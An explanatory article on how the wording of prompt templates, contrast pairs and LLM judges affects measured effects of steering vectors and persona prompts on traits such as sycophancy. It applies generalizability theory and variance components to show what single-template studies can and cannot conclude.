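# How much a steering or persona result depends on the choice of prompt template

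## How a trait is steered and scored, and where wording enters

A large language model answers in a recognisable manner, usually polite, helpful and a little cautious. Researchers have two common ways of changing that manner without retraining the model. One is a persona prompt, which tells the model to act as a certain character or with a certain trait. The other is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers then measure how much a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) has changed.

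The measurement also depends on wording, because somebody has to write the instructions that bring the trait out, the questions that test for it and the rubric for scoring the answers. Much of this text consists of prompt templates, which are fixed wording with gaps for each new question or answer. Two researchers who agree on what sycophancy is could still write different templates, and their scores might differ for that reason alone. No published study seems to have varied the templates, the texts used to compute the vector, the test questions and the judge together for a steered trait, so estimates of how much each one matters have to come from experiments that vary one or two of them.

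### Building a sycophancy vector

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, is the source of a widely copied method, which Feng, Zhao and colleagues describe in *PERSONA* (2026). A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, uses the rubric to score answers from 0 to 100. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and the other half to test it.

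For sycophancy, one prompt in each pair instructs the model to flatter and the other instructs it to be candid. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), which studies steering in school assessment, uses a flattering prompt that instructs the model to agree with users and "tell them what they want to hear", even if that makes its answers less accurate. The model then answers questions that give it something to agree with. For example, one question in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) invites it to confirm that social media have made society shallower. The model will tend to agree warmly under the flattering prompt and to weigh the claim under the candid one. The two answers form a contrast pair, in which one text shows the trait and the other shows its opposite.

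Some answers disobey their instruction, so a judge, which can be a model or a person, first scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. Wu and Henriksson, following the original recipe, keep an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini gives it at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses five pairs of system prompts and asks forty questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 400 answers. Answers to a trait-eliciting prompt are kept if they score above 50, and answers to an opposite prompt are kept if they score below 50.

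The next step happens inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are its activations. For each surviving answer, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer. The steering vector *v* is then the mean for the trait answers minus the mean for the opposite answers:

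*v* = mean(*h* over sycophantic answers) − mean(*h* over candid answers)

Here *h* stands for the averaged activations of one answer. In a toy model with two numbers per token, sycophantic answers might average (2, 5) and candid ones (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (1, 4). The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have thousands of numbers per token.

Studies that use this same recipe generate very different numbers of answers. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues cross 20 questions with five phrasings of the trait instruction to get 100 answers. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues start from five prompt pairs for each of 240 traits and generate 2,400 answers on each side.

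### Adding the vector and scoring the result

To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the activations at the chosen layer while the model writes a new answer:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of steering. A positive α pushes towards sycophancy and a negative one towards candour. The model answers the test questions with no instruction about the trait, once with the vector and once without it, and the judge scores both sets of answers. The steering effect is the trait score with steering minus the score without it, on the same questions and with the same template. Zeng and colleagues steered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b towards sycophancy and measured an effect of 32.7 points, averaged over the layers they tried.

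The effect is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so it depends equally on both. With α at 1, Feng and colleagues raised the trait "outgoing" from 45.4 to 85.0, an effect of 39.6 points, but raised "calm" only from 96.1 to 96.6. The unsteered model already scored close to the maximum on "calm", so the small effect doesn't show that the calm vector is weak. Likewise, a test template that makes the unsteered model sound more sycophantic shrinks the measured effect, even if the steered answers stay the same.

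The score also describes what the model wrote, which can differ from what it chose to do. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had a steered model play short economic games for imaginary dollars. In one game, the model decided how much to pay a partner it had harmed. As they turned up an altruism vector, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the sum offered rose by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the model in a trust game wrote more forgivingly but sent its partner less money. So a large steering effect on a 0–100 scale is strictly a change in how one judge rates the answers.

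### The same path with a persona prompt

Persona prompting is the easier experiment because it needs no access to activations. The researcher describes a character, gives the model a personality questionnaire made for people, and adds up the answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gives the model a persona and instructs it to answer as that persona would. The prompt then presents the whole questionnaire at once, as a numbered list with entries such as "Does your mood often go up and down?", and the model must return all its answers in one structured block with no other text.

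Other researchers set up the same test differently. A template in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents one statement at a time, after the words "I see myself as someone who". The model must reply with one of five exact phrases, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and a second template lists the phrases in reverse order. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measure the probability the model assigns to each of the five answer options and treat those probabilities as its response, without having it write anything.

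An item is one test question or one questionnaire statement. Questionnaire experiments have no vector, so they have no extraction step, and they usually have no judge because each option already has a number. However, they have more wording around the item. Schwager and colleagues split their prompt into the persona description, the task instruction, the statement and the option symbols (1 to 5, A to E and so on). A researcher could reasonably write any of these four parts differently without changing the intended meaning.

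The two routes can also be combined. Feng and colleagues gave steered models the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 44 statements about personality. They doubted that a model's reports about itself match its behaviour, so they had GPT-4o turn each statement into a short scenario and GPT-4.1-mini rate the model's reaction on a five-point scale. This method therefore also requires choosing the wording of a judge's rubric.

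### Where a template enters

In a steering experiment, templates come in at three points.

The extraction template is the fixed wording around the contrast pairs used to build the vector. Zeng and colleagues began with a system message of the form "You are a … assistant", with the name of the trait in the gap, and then added the particular instruction. With "evil" in the gap, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples, so the standard procedure yielded no vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not use a system message because they worked with base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Instead, they described a man called Alex who "has an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him", and let the model continue a sentence that begins with "If Alex". Both frames are meant to yield a vector for the same trait, but whether they yield the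 same vector has to be tested by experiment.

The test template is the fixed wording around the questions used to test a steered or persona-prompted model. Zeng and colleagues add almost none, sending only the question as a user message in the model's usual chat format. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, add a neutral system prompt that asks the model to answer naturally and briefly and to avoid sounding like an AI. Asking for natural, brief answers might well affect how talkative or warm the model seems, and the study measured extraversion and agreeableness.

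The judge template is the instruction and rubric for the model that scores the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues let their judge reply with either a number from 0 to 100 or the word REFUSAL, to distinguish refusals from low scores. Zeng and colleagues end their template by requiring a single integer and no extra text, so even a refusal gets a number. Bhandari and colleagues list features the judge should look for, such as "talkativeness" for extraversion, and ask for a short explanation before a rating from 1 to 5. Their appendix also includes a template labeled "fluency" that is actually a template for rating the personality trait again. This may be only a mistake in the appendix, but if the judge received that text, the paper's fluency scores are a second set of trait scores.

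When a judge filters the answers used to build the vector, the wording of its template affects which contrast pairs are kept. Changing the rubric could therefore change the vector as well as the final score.

### The other choices

Even with the same template, the experiment could have used different contrast pairs (other instructions for the five, or other questions), different test items or a different judge. The model's answers could also have differed because of sampling, in which a model picks each next word partly at random and so can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. Bhandari and colleagues used 0.4, and Zeng and colleagues used 1.0 whenever they drew several answers to a question. They also set no overall random seed, so nobody can regenerate exactly the same answers from their code.

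The trait score also depends on the layer and the strength α, which can affect it far more than any other choice. Feng and colleagues steered one model towards carelessness at five layers, using the same strength each time. The trait score was 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. The unsteered model scored 2.8.

Still, a layer is a different sort of choice from a template. Researchers pick the layer because it works best, and they can defend it as part of the method. Hardly anyone would defend one phrasing of "answer briefly" as better than the next, and a reader who hears that a vector makes a model careless will assume that the result does not hang on such a phrasing. (The search for the best layer has its own trap. Feng and colleagues appear to have chosen layer 20 on the same held-out questions that supply their reported trait scores, which probably flatters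 those scores a little.)

### Variance, and what a fixed choice hides

The usual measure of how much scores differ is their variance: take each score's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. Suppose that a researcher tests a sycophancy vector on two questions under each of two test templates and finds these steering effects:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
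| Template A | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Template B | 15 | 25 | 20 |

Under template A alone, each score lies 5 points from the mean of 40, so the variance is 25. Under template B it is also 25. The four scores taken together have a mean of 30 and a variance of 125. The questions contribute 25 of that. The templates contribute the other 100, because their means of 40 and 20 each lie 10 points from 30. (In generalizability theory, the statistics of measurements with several sources of error, templates and questions are facets, and the 100 and the 25 are variance components.)

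Suppose the researcher had used only template A. The paper would report an effect of 40 with a modest spread, and readers could not detect the missing 100 from its data. Adding more questions and answers would make the estimate of 40 more precise, but would not show that anyone using template B would get 20.

Real studies can look very precise in this way. Zeng and colleagues drew about 200 answers for each combination of trait, layer and strength. At their highest strength, the scores within a combination had an average standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 16.9 points. If the answers were independent, the standard error of a mean of 200 answers (its typical distance from the mean that endless repetition would give) would be 16.9 divided by the square root of 200, or about 1.2 points. The true figure is somewhat larger, since several answers respond to the same question.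 But even a correct figure would cover only the variation from sampling answers and choosing questions, not the effect of changing the test template, because the study used only one.

### What current studies vary

The table below summarizes the methods of five steering papers from 2025 and 2026, four of which have already been mentioned. The fifth, *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026), steers models towards traits that could harm a user in a mental-health crisis, then has them answer messages from people in distress. Two of the five papers score something other than the steered trait. Wu and Henriksson's main judge grades the quality of school answers, and Chia and colleagues' judge grades how well a reply handles a crisis.

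| Study | Texts behind the vector | Test templates | Test items and answers | Judges for the main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts per trait, from an existing dataset | 1 | Big Five questions and everyday situations | 1 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 5 instruction pairs, 20 questions | 1 (3 in a side experiment on one trait) | 20 items, 10 answers each | 1, plus 1 as a check |
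| Wu and Henriksson | 5 instruction pairs, 20 questions | 1 | 10 school tasks, 10 answers each | 1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Opposed instructions in one fixed frame | 1 | 40 questions per trait, about 200 answers per setting | 1, plus 1 as a check |
| Chia and colleagues | 40 questions, 3 answers each | 1 | 2,046 user messages, 1 answer each | 1, with 2 rubrics |

The studies put most of their effort into items and answers. Chia and colleagues use the most items, with 2,046 messages, and a result that holds across that many is unlikely to depend on a few odd ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues run their significance tests across the test questions, which is the right way to check whether an effect would hold on new questions. But most of these studies use only one test template and one judge for their main results. The second judges in the table check only part of the data.

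The five instruction pairs give the extraction step some variety, but the recipe pools all the answers into one mean before anyone looks at the differences. Pooling probably makes the vector less dependent on any single phrasing, which is a good reason to do it, but it also discards the information needed to measure that dependence. To measure it, a researcher would have to build a separate vector from each of the five pairs and steer with each one.

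*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that design. It compares vectors built with different types of prompt on many datasets, using 250 training samples and 500 test samples for each combination of prompt type and dataset. The score is the change in how strongly the model favours one answer over another, calculated from its output numbers, so no judge or judge template can add variation.

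## The statistical model for a steering result

Most steering studies vary the test questions and hold nearly everything else constant. To work out how much the constant parts matter, researchers need an account of where the variation in scores comes from, and generalizability theory gives one. Psychologists developed it for tests of people, in which a student's mark might change with the examiner or the essay topic. The defining treatment is *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later, extensive one.

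Classical test theory divides an observed score into a true score and a single random error. Generalizability theory splits that error into parts with separate causes. Its users estimate the size of each part and, as Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, ignore significance tests. This suits steering research because, with thousands of answers, even a tiny difference between two templates can be statistically significant.

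### What counts as the same measurement

An analysis starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever the researcher wants to tell apart using the scores. In a school test, it is the students. In a steering study, it could be steering methods, models or traits, as when the question is whether sycophancy is easier to steer than evil. The other sources of variation, such as templates, items and judges, are called facets.

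Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines an investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. She decides which essay topics and which raters she would accept. If any of these raters could mark essays on any of these topics, all the possible pairings of topic and rater make up her universe of admissible observations. Smith might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another investigator might want high-school teachers. Neither choice is wrong, but a result that holds across Smith's raters may not hold across the other investigator's.

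Which templates are admissible is a matter of judgement, and two recent papers set different limits. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, accepts rewordings that keep the rubric and the scale but change the order of the descriptors, the role given to the judge or the type of output requested. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also holds the answer format and the amount of reasoning constant, because changing them might change what the score measures. So Kishore might accept both a judge template that asks for only a number and one that asks for a short explanation first, but Messing would probably not accept both.

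Kishore points out that paraphrases that alter the rubric make the measurement look worse than it is, while nearly identical paraphrases make it look better. The tutorial recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection. Some steering templates would be hard for these experts to judge. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, used a system prompt to instruct the model to avoid sounding like an AI. Someone who studies extraversion could argue that this instruction changes the trait being tested, so the prompt doesn't belong in the same universe as a bare question.

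### Crossed and nested, random and fixed

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. A facet is nested in another if each condition of the second has its own set of conditions from the first. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had 30 learners of Mandarin write two stories and two emails each, and had two people and seven language models score all 120 texts. The raters are crossed with the tasks. The tasks are nested in the two task types, since each task is either a story or an email.

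When traits are the object of measurement, contrast sets and items are usually nested in the trait. Answers that contrast flattery with candour can't produce a vector for evil, and a question that invites the model to agree with a doubtful claim is unlikely to reveal cruelty. Nesting makes some effects inseparable. If one contrast set gives a stronger sycophancy vector than another, its author may write better pairs in general or may just have done well on sycophancy. A researcher could find out by having each author write a set for every trait, which would cross authors with traits. If the objects are steering methods or models, they can all share the same contrast sets and questions, so the problem doesn't arise.

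A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger collection, and fixed if the researcher would use exactly the same conditions again. Song and colleagues treat tasks and raters as random, but task type as fixed because every form of their test would contain both stories and emails. Researchers seldom literally draw their conditions at random, and Brennan calls the assumption that they do a useful idealization.

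Fixing a facet can change the result a great deal. Brennan reanalyses a science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as finding out why fish were dying in a lake, and three raters marked each one. For five tasks and one rater, the reliability is .70 if the tasks stand for other tasks like them, but .93 if they are fixed. The same data give both figures because some students did unusually well on particular tasks, which counts as error when the aim is to measure ability in science generally, but as signal when the aim is to measure ability on these five tasks. If every facet is fixed, the error is zero by definition, though Brennan notes that no measurement procedure is that precise.

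Researchers should normally treat test templates as random, because readers who are told that a vector makes a model sycophantic rarely take the claim to apply only under one system prompt. How to treat judges is more debatable. Messing treats judge models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. Kishore allows either treatment, as long as the paper states which claim it makes. A company that will always monitor its models with the same judge can reasonably treat that judge as fixed, but a reader who wants to know whether the model really became more sycophantic will want a result that other competent judges would also have given.

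### An example with simulated ratings

Kishore's tutorial works through a full analysis of simulated data. Kishore generated the scores from variances chosen in advance, so the results illustrate the method and don't describe any actual language model. In the imagined study, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time on an assignment. Three language models score how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 scores. The wordings are judge templates, the models are judges, and the requests are the objects of measurement.

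Most studies would check only whether repeated runs agree. Here they do. For the twelve combinations of judge and template, agreement across the five runs ranges from .91 to .94, with a median of .93, where 1 would be perfect. Kishore then estimates how much each facet contributes. This step is called a generalizability study, or G-study, and it gives these variance components:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
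|---|---|---|
| Requests (the signal) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Templates | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Judges | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Requests × templates | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Requests × judges | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Templates × judges | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Requests × templates × judges | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and unexplained variation | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The judge component (0.077) measures how much judges differ in overall harshness. The interaction between requests and judges (0.154) measures how much they disagree about which requests are better. Harshness lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect how the requests rank, but it does affect whether a request reaches a pass mark.

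The theory therefore has two error variances. Relative error variance, written σ²(δ), contains only the components that can change the order of the objects. Absolute error variance, σ²(Δ), also contains the components that move all the scores up or down. For one run with one template and one judge, Kishore's components give:

σ²(δ) = 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386

σ²(Δ) = 0.386 + 0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009 = 0.525

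Each error variance has its own coefficient, which compares the signal with the signal plus the error. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², uses relative error and is the closest equivalent to ordinary reliability. The dependability coefficient, Φ, uses absolute error:

Eρ² = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = .74

Φ = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.525) = .67

The repeated runs agree at about .93, but a score from one configuration generalizes to other templates and judges at only .74. The gap arises because a judge's quirks with a given template recur in every run. If a judge overrates a certain request under a certain rubric, it will tend to do so all five times, and this consistency counts as signal in the agreement figure. Counting the three interactions that involve requests as signal gives 1.367 / 1.475, or .93, which matches the agreement between runs.

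The next step, a decision study or D-study, predicts the precision of other designs. The researcher divides each error component by the number of conditions that the final score averages over. With two judges, for instance, the interaction between requests and judges falls from 0.154 to 0.077. Kishore's projections include these:

| Templates × judges × runs | Calls per request | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
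| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

Repeating the same configuration five times raises the generalizability coefficient only from .74 to .78, while four calls spread over two templates and two judges raise it to .88. The size of this advantage depends on the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so it might be smaller with other judges. But the same logic applies to the real science assessment in Brennan's report, where students' scores varied greatly from task to task and the raters hardly disagreed. Ten tasks with one rater each give a dependability of .80, while five tasks with three raters each give only .70, even though they require 15 marks instead of 10.

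Kishore's example also shows that a few templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates matter. The template component is estimated at 0.053, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996 because it rests on only four templates. The interval for the judge component, which rests on three judges, reaches 4.136. A steering study that compares two or three test templates can show that wording matters, but it can't measure the size of the effect with any precision.

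A dependable score can still be wrong. Kishore made all the simulated judges favor long answers, adding 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The averaged score still agreed with the simulated human raters well enough to meet the usual standards, but part of what the analysis counted as signal came from length. The same could happen in a steering study. If a vector makes answers longer and every judge rates longer answers as warmer, the measured effect on warmth will persist across judges and templates but will be partly spurious.

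### A model for the steering effect

The same approach works for steering if the score is the steering effect (steered minus unsteered). No study seems to have varied all the facets together, so the model below is mainly useful for showing what the partial studies estimate and what they leave out.

Let the objects of measurement be traits, marked *o*. The facets are contrast sets (*c*), test templates (*t*), items (*i*), judges (*j*) and runs (*r*). To keep the model manageable, a contrast set here includes its extraction template and a judge includes its judge template, although a larger study could separate them. A colon means "nested in", so *c:o* stands for contrast sets nested in traits. The effect measured in one run is then:

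effect = μ + *o* + *t* + *j* + *tj* + *c:o* + *i:o* + *ot* + *oj* + *ct:o* + … + *r*

Here μ is the average effect over everything, and each later term is a deviation from it. The dots stand for the remaining interactions. Each term has a variance component, and the most important ones have plain interpretations:

| Component | What would make it large | Counts as error for |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(*o*) | Some traits are easier to steer than others | Nothing (it is the signal) |
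| σ²(*t*) | Steering works better under some test templates, for every trait alike | Absolute scores only |
| σ²(*j*) | Some judges report larger effects, for every trait alike | Absolute scores only |
| σ²(*c:o*) | Different contrast sets for the same trait give stronger or weaker vectors | Rankings and absolute scores |
| σ²(*i:o*) | Some questions about a trait respond more to steering than others | Rankings and absolute scores |
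| σ²(*ot*) | A template helps the steering of some traits and hinders that of others | Rankings and absolute scores |
| σ²(*oj*) | Judges disagree about which traits moved most | Rankings and absolute scores |
| σ²(*ct:o*) | A vector works under one template and fails under another | Rankings and absolute scores |

Each trait has its own contrast sets and items, so these can distort a ranking of traits even without an interaction. If the sycophancy questions happen to be unusually responsive to steering, sycophancy will look easier to steer than it is. Templates that every trait shares can distort the ranking only if their effect differs between traits.

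Suppose now that a study averages over *C* contrast sets, *T* test templates, *I* items, *J* judges and *R* runs, with *C* and *I* counted separately for each trait. The two error variances are:

σ²(δ) = σ²(*c:o*)/*C* + σ²(*i:o*)/*I* + σ²(*ot*)/*T* + σ²(*oj*)/*J* + σ²(*ct:o*)/*CT* + … + σ²(*r*)/*CTIR*

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(*t*)/*T* + σ²(*j*)/*J* + σ²(*tj*)/*TJ*

The coefficients have the same form as before:

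Eρ² = σ²(*o*) / [σ²(*o*) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(*o*) / [σ²(*o*) + σ²(Δ)]

The run term has no *J* in its divisor because all the judges normally read the same answers. If the steered model happened to write an unusually flattering answer, a second judge would see that same answer, and only a new run could average out the luck. (Judges that score with some randomness add a further term, which does shrink with more judges.)

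The divisor *C* applies only when the researcher steers with a separate vector from each contrast set and averages the effects. The standard recipe's pooled vector may not reduce the error by the same amount, because a model's response to an averaged vector may differ from its average response to the separate vectors. The pooled vector is also a single condition of the contrast-set facet, so a study that uses only one pooled vector cannot estimate σ²(*c:o*).

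Neither coefficient is purely a property of the test, since both depend on how different the traits are. Adding a trait that hardly responds to steering would increase σ²(*o*) and so raise both coefficients, even if each effect were measured no more precisely. Studies with few traits also estimate σ²(*o*) badly. For these reasons Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of language-model benchmarks, prefers to report the smallest difference between two objects that the test can reliably detect:

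minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The 2 is there because both of the compared scores contain error. In Anand's data, the uncertainty was around 7% either way for this figure but over 100% for the variance between systems, even though that study compared 42 systems. A steering study of the Big Five has only five traits.

### What subtracting the baseline removes

A test template can affect the unsteered model as well as the steered one. The table below uses invented trait scores to separate the two cases:

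| Test template | Without steering | With steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Template B lowers the model's sycophancy score by 20 points relative to template A, both with and without steering, so subtracting the unsteered score removes the difference. Template C gives the same baseline as B, but the vector has only half the effect under C. Subtraction can't remove that difference because it is in the steering effect itself. The component σ²(*t*) in the steering model therefore measures only how much templates change the effect of steering. Evidence that rewording a prompt changes a model's unsteered trait scores is not enough to show that it changes steering effects.

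More formally, suppose that a template shifts the steered score by *a* and the unsteered score by *b*. It then shifts the effect by *a* − *b*, and over many templates the variance of that shift is:

var(*a* − *b*) = var(*a*) + var(*b*) − 2 cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is large if templates that raise one score also raise the other. If the two shifts are always equal, the variance of their difference is zero. But if a researcher takes the steered scores from one template and the unsteered scores from another, chosen independently, the covariance is zero and the two variances add. So both scores must come from the same template, items and judge.

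The cancellation can fail even then, because trait scores have a maximum, as happened with the calm vector of Feng and colleagues. A template that raises the baseline close to the maximum leaves the vector little room to raise the score further, so a difference in the baseline becomes a difference in the steering effect.

Subtraction can also add noise. The unsteered model needs no vector, so a researcher can generate its answers once and compare several vectors with them. If those answers happen to be unusually candid, every vector will look a little stronger than it is. Generating more unsteered answers corrects this error, but building more vectors doesn't.

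Subtraction also removes signal along with error, which is a more serious problem. In Brennan's synthetic example, ten people each have two positively correlated scores. The scores have generalizability coefficients of .64 and .59, but their difference has a coefficient of only .30. Subtracting cancels some of the error, but it also cancels most of the real variation between people, because someone with a high true score on one measure usually has a high one on the other.

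Psychologists have often criticized difference scores on these grounds. Brennan considers the criticism frequently unwarranted, because a low coefficient doesn't reflect how large the average difference is. In the same data, the coefficient for distinguishing people's differences from zero is .50, compared with .30 for ranking people by their differences. The same could easily happen in steering studies. If five vectors all raise their traits by between 30 and 40 points, a study might show conclusively that steering works without showing which trait it works on best.

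### Studies of a single trait

A study that steers only sycophancy, with one method and one model, has nothing to rank. It has no variance between objects, so neither coefficient has any meaning. What it can report is the mean steering effect with a standard error that covers every random facet:

SE² = σ²(*c*)/*C* + σ²(*t*)/*T* + σ²(*i*)/*I* + σ²(*j*)/*J* + interactions and runs

Messing uses a formula of this kind for the mean score on a benchmark. The component σ²(*t*) now includes both the templates' general effect on steering and their particular effect on sycophancy. A researcher who tests only one trait can't separate these effects, but doesn't need to for the standard error, because both make results vary between templates.

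In the invented example from the previous section, two questions gave steering effects of 35 and 45 under template A, and 15 and 25 under template B. That section divided by the number of scores because it described the spread of those four scores alone. Estimating the spread among all admissible templates from a sample of two requires dividing by one less than the number of templates. This gives a variance of 200 for templates, from the means of 40 and 20, and 50 for questions, from the means of 25 and 35.

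A researcher who used only template A would report an effect of 40. With two questions, the usual standard error would be √(50/2), or 5 points. As an estimate of the effect across admissible templates, 40 has a standard error of √(200 + 50/2), or 15 points. With a thousand questions, the usual standard error would shrink to about 0.2, but the one that includes variation between templates would still be about 14. Messing's simulations show that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the right value less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a figure that depends on one prompt and one judge.

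Using both templates gives a mean effect of 30 with a standard error of √(200/2 + 50/2), or about 11 points. That is still very imprecise, and two templates are too few to estimate the between-template variance of 200 with any confidence. But the researcher now has some evidence of how much the template matters.

If the researcher fixes the template, the template term disappears from the formula and the small standard error is correct. The result then applies only to sycophancy under template A, and the paper should describe it that way.

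### The limit set by a single template

When a study does compare several traits, using one test template puts an upper limit on how reliably it can rank them. In the formula for relative error, set *T* to 1 and let the numbers of contrast sets, items, judges and runs grow without end. Every term with one of those numbers in its divisor shrinks to nothing. The interaction between traits and templates stays, because its only divisor is *T*:

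σ²(δ) → σ²(*ot*)

Eρ² → σ²(*o*) / [σ²(*o*) + σ²(*ot*)]

So if template A suits sycophancy but not evil, we cannot discover this by asking more questions under template A. Anand derives the same limit for benchmarks that rely on a single judge, with the interaction between systems and judges in place of σ²(*ot*), and measures it for real judges. The algebra is standard and holds for any facet with a single condition. The limit is even lower for absolute scores because the denominator includes σ²(*t*) as well as σ²(*ot*).

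The number of questions needed also rises steeply as the coefficient approaches its limit. Suppose that σ²(*o*) is 100, σ²(*ot*) is 25 and σ²(*i:o*) is 400, and that the other components are negligible. The limit with one template is then .80. A coefficient of .75 requires 48 questions per trait, .79 requires 253, and no number of questions is enough for .80. With two templates, 32 questions per trait are enough for .80.

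Many steering studies have one test template, one judge and one pooled vector per trait, so several interactions stay in the denominator together. If only the items and runs increase, the limit is:

Eρ² → σ²(*o*) / [σ²(*o*) + σ²(*c:o*) + σ²(*ot*) + σ²(*oj*) + their interactions]

A researcher can't detect the problem by calculating a reliability coefficient from the same data. With a single template, the analysis can't separate the real differences between traits from their particular reactions to that template, so it counts both as signal. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. As the number of items grows, the calculated coefficient approaches 1, while the true coefficient approaches the limit.

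The science assessment illustrates how large this gap can be in real data, if we treat its tasks as templates and its raters as items. Brennan's variance components imply that two raters who marked the same single task would agree at about .84, but that one rater's mark on one task generalizes to other tasks at only about .32. Adding raters would push the apparent reliability towards 1 but the real one to no more than .38. Nobody has shown that traits and templates interact this strongly in steering, and they may not, but a study with one template cannot measure the interaction.

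Repeating such a study doesn't solve the problem either. Brennan describes a testing organization that defends its essay scoring by citing many analyses, each using a different essay topic and showing high agreement between two raters. Each figure counts the writers' reactions to a single topic as ability, and averaging the figures doesn't remove that error. Similarly, ten steering papers that each report precise results under a different template don't show that templates are unimportant, unless someone compares the same traits across templates.

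An additional study helps if it tests the same traits with at least two templates. Brennan notes that it can be smaller than the main study and still separate the two kinds of variation, at least approximately.

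## Experiments that change the texts a vector is built from

Several teams have built more than one vector for the same trait, changing the extraction template or the contrast pairs, and then tested every vector in the same way. Changing the texts often changes the vector's direction greatly, but its average effect much less.

### Seven templates and one test

The most thorough comparison is in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Joschka Braun and four colleagues. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same experiments in more detail. The team steered Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with one dataset per behaviour. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after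 a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted.

Their extraction templates combine up to three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven possible combinations, excluding the bare question, which offers no contrast. In the simplest template, a contrast pair is the same question followed by "A" in one text and "B" in the other. When a template has no filled-in answer, the contrast comes from the instructions or the examples, and the team recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

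Each vector came from 250 contrast pairs and faced 500 other questions, which had no instructions or examples. The output numbers behind the score are logits, which a model assigns to every possible next token before it picks one. A higher logit means a more likely token, and the steering effect on a question is the change in the gap between two logits:

effect = [logit(trait answer) − logit(other answer)] with steering − [the same gap] without steering

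An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 2.7. The model writes no text, so sampling adds no noise.

Averaged over all datasets, every template had a positive effect and none was clearly best. On the six datasets easiest to steer, the mean effects were between 2.12 and 3.15, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. On the six hardest, some templates had a negative mean effect. Datasets that were easy to steer with one template's vector were usually easy with another's, and for many pairs of templates the correlation across datasets was above .8.

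The correlation between templates gives a rough idea of how much traits and extraction templates interact. If two templates correlate at .8, about a fifth of the variation between behaviours measured with either template is specific to that template. Averaging the effects of both templates' vectors would reduce this share to about a ninth. Braun doesn't estimate variance components, so these figures are only converted from the correlations, but they suggest a modest, though not negligible, interaction.

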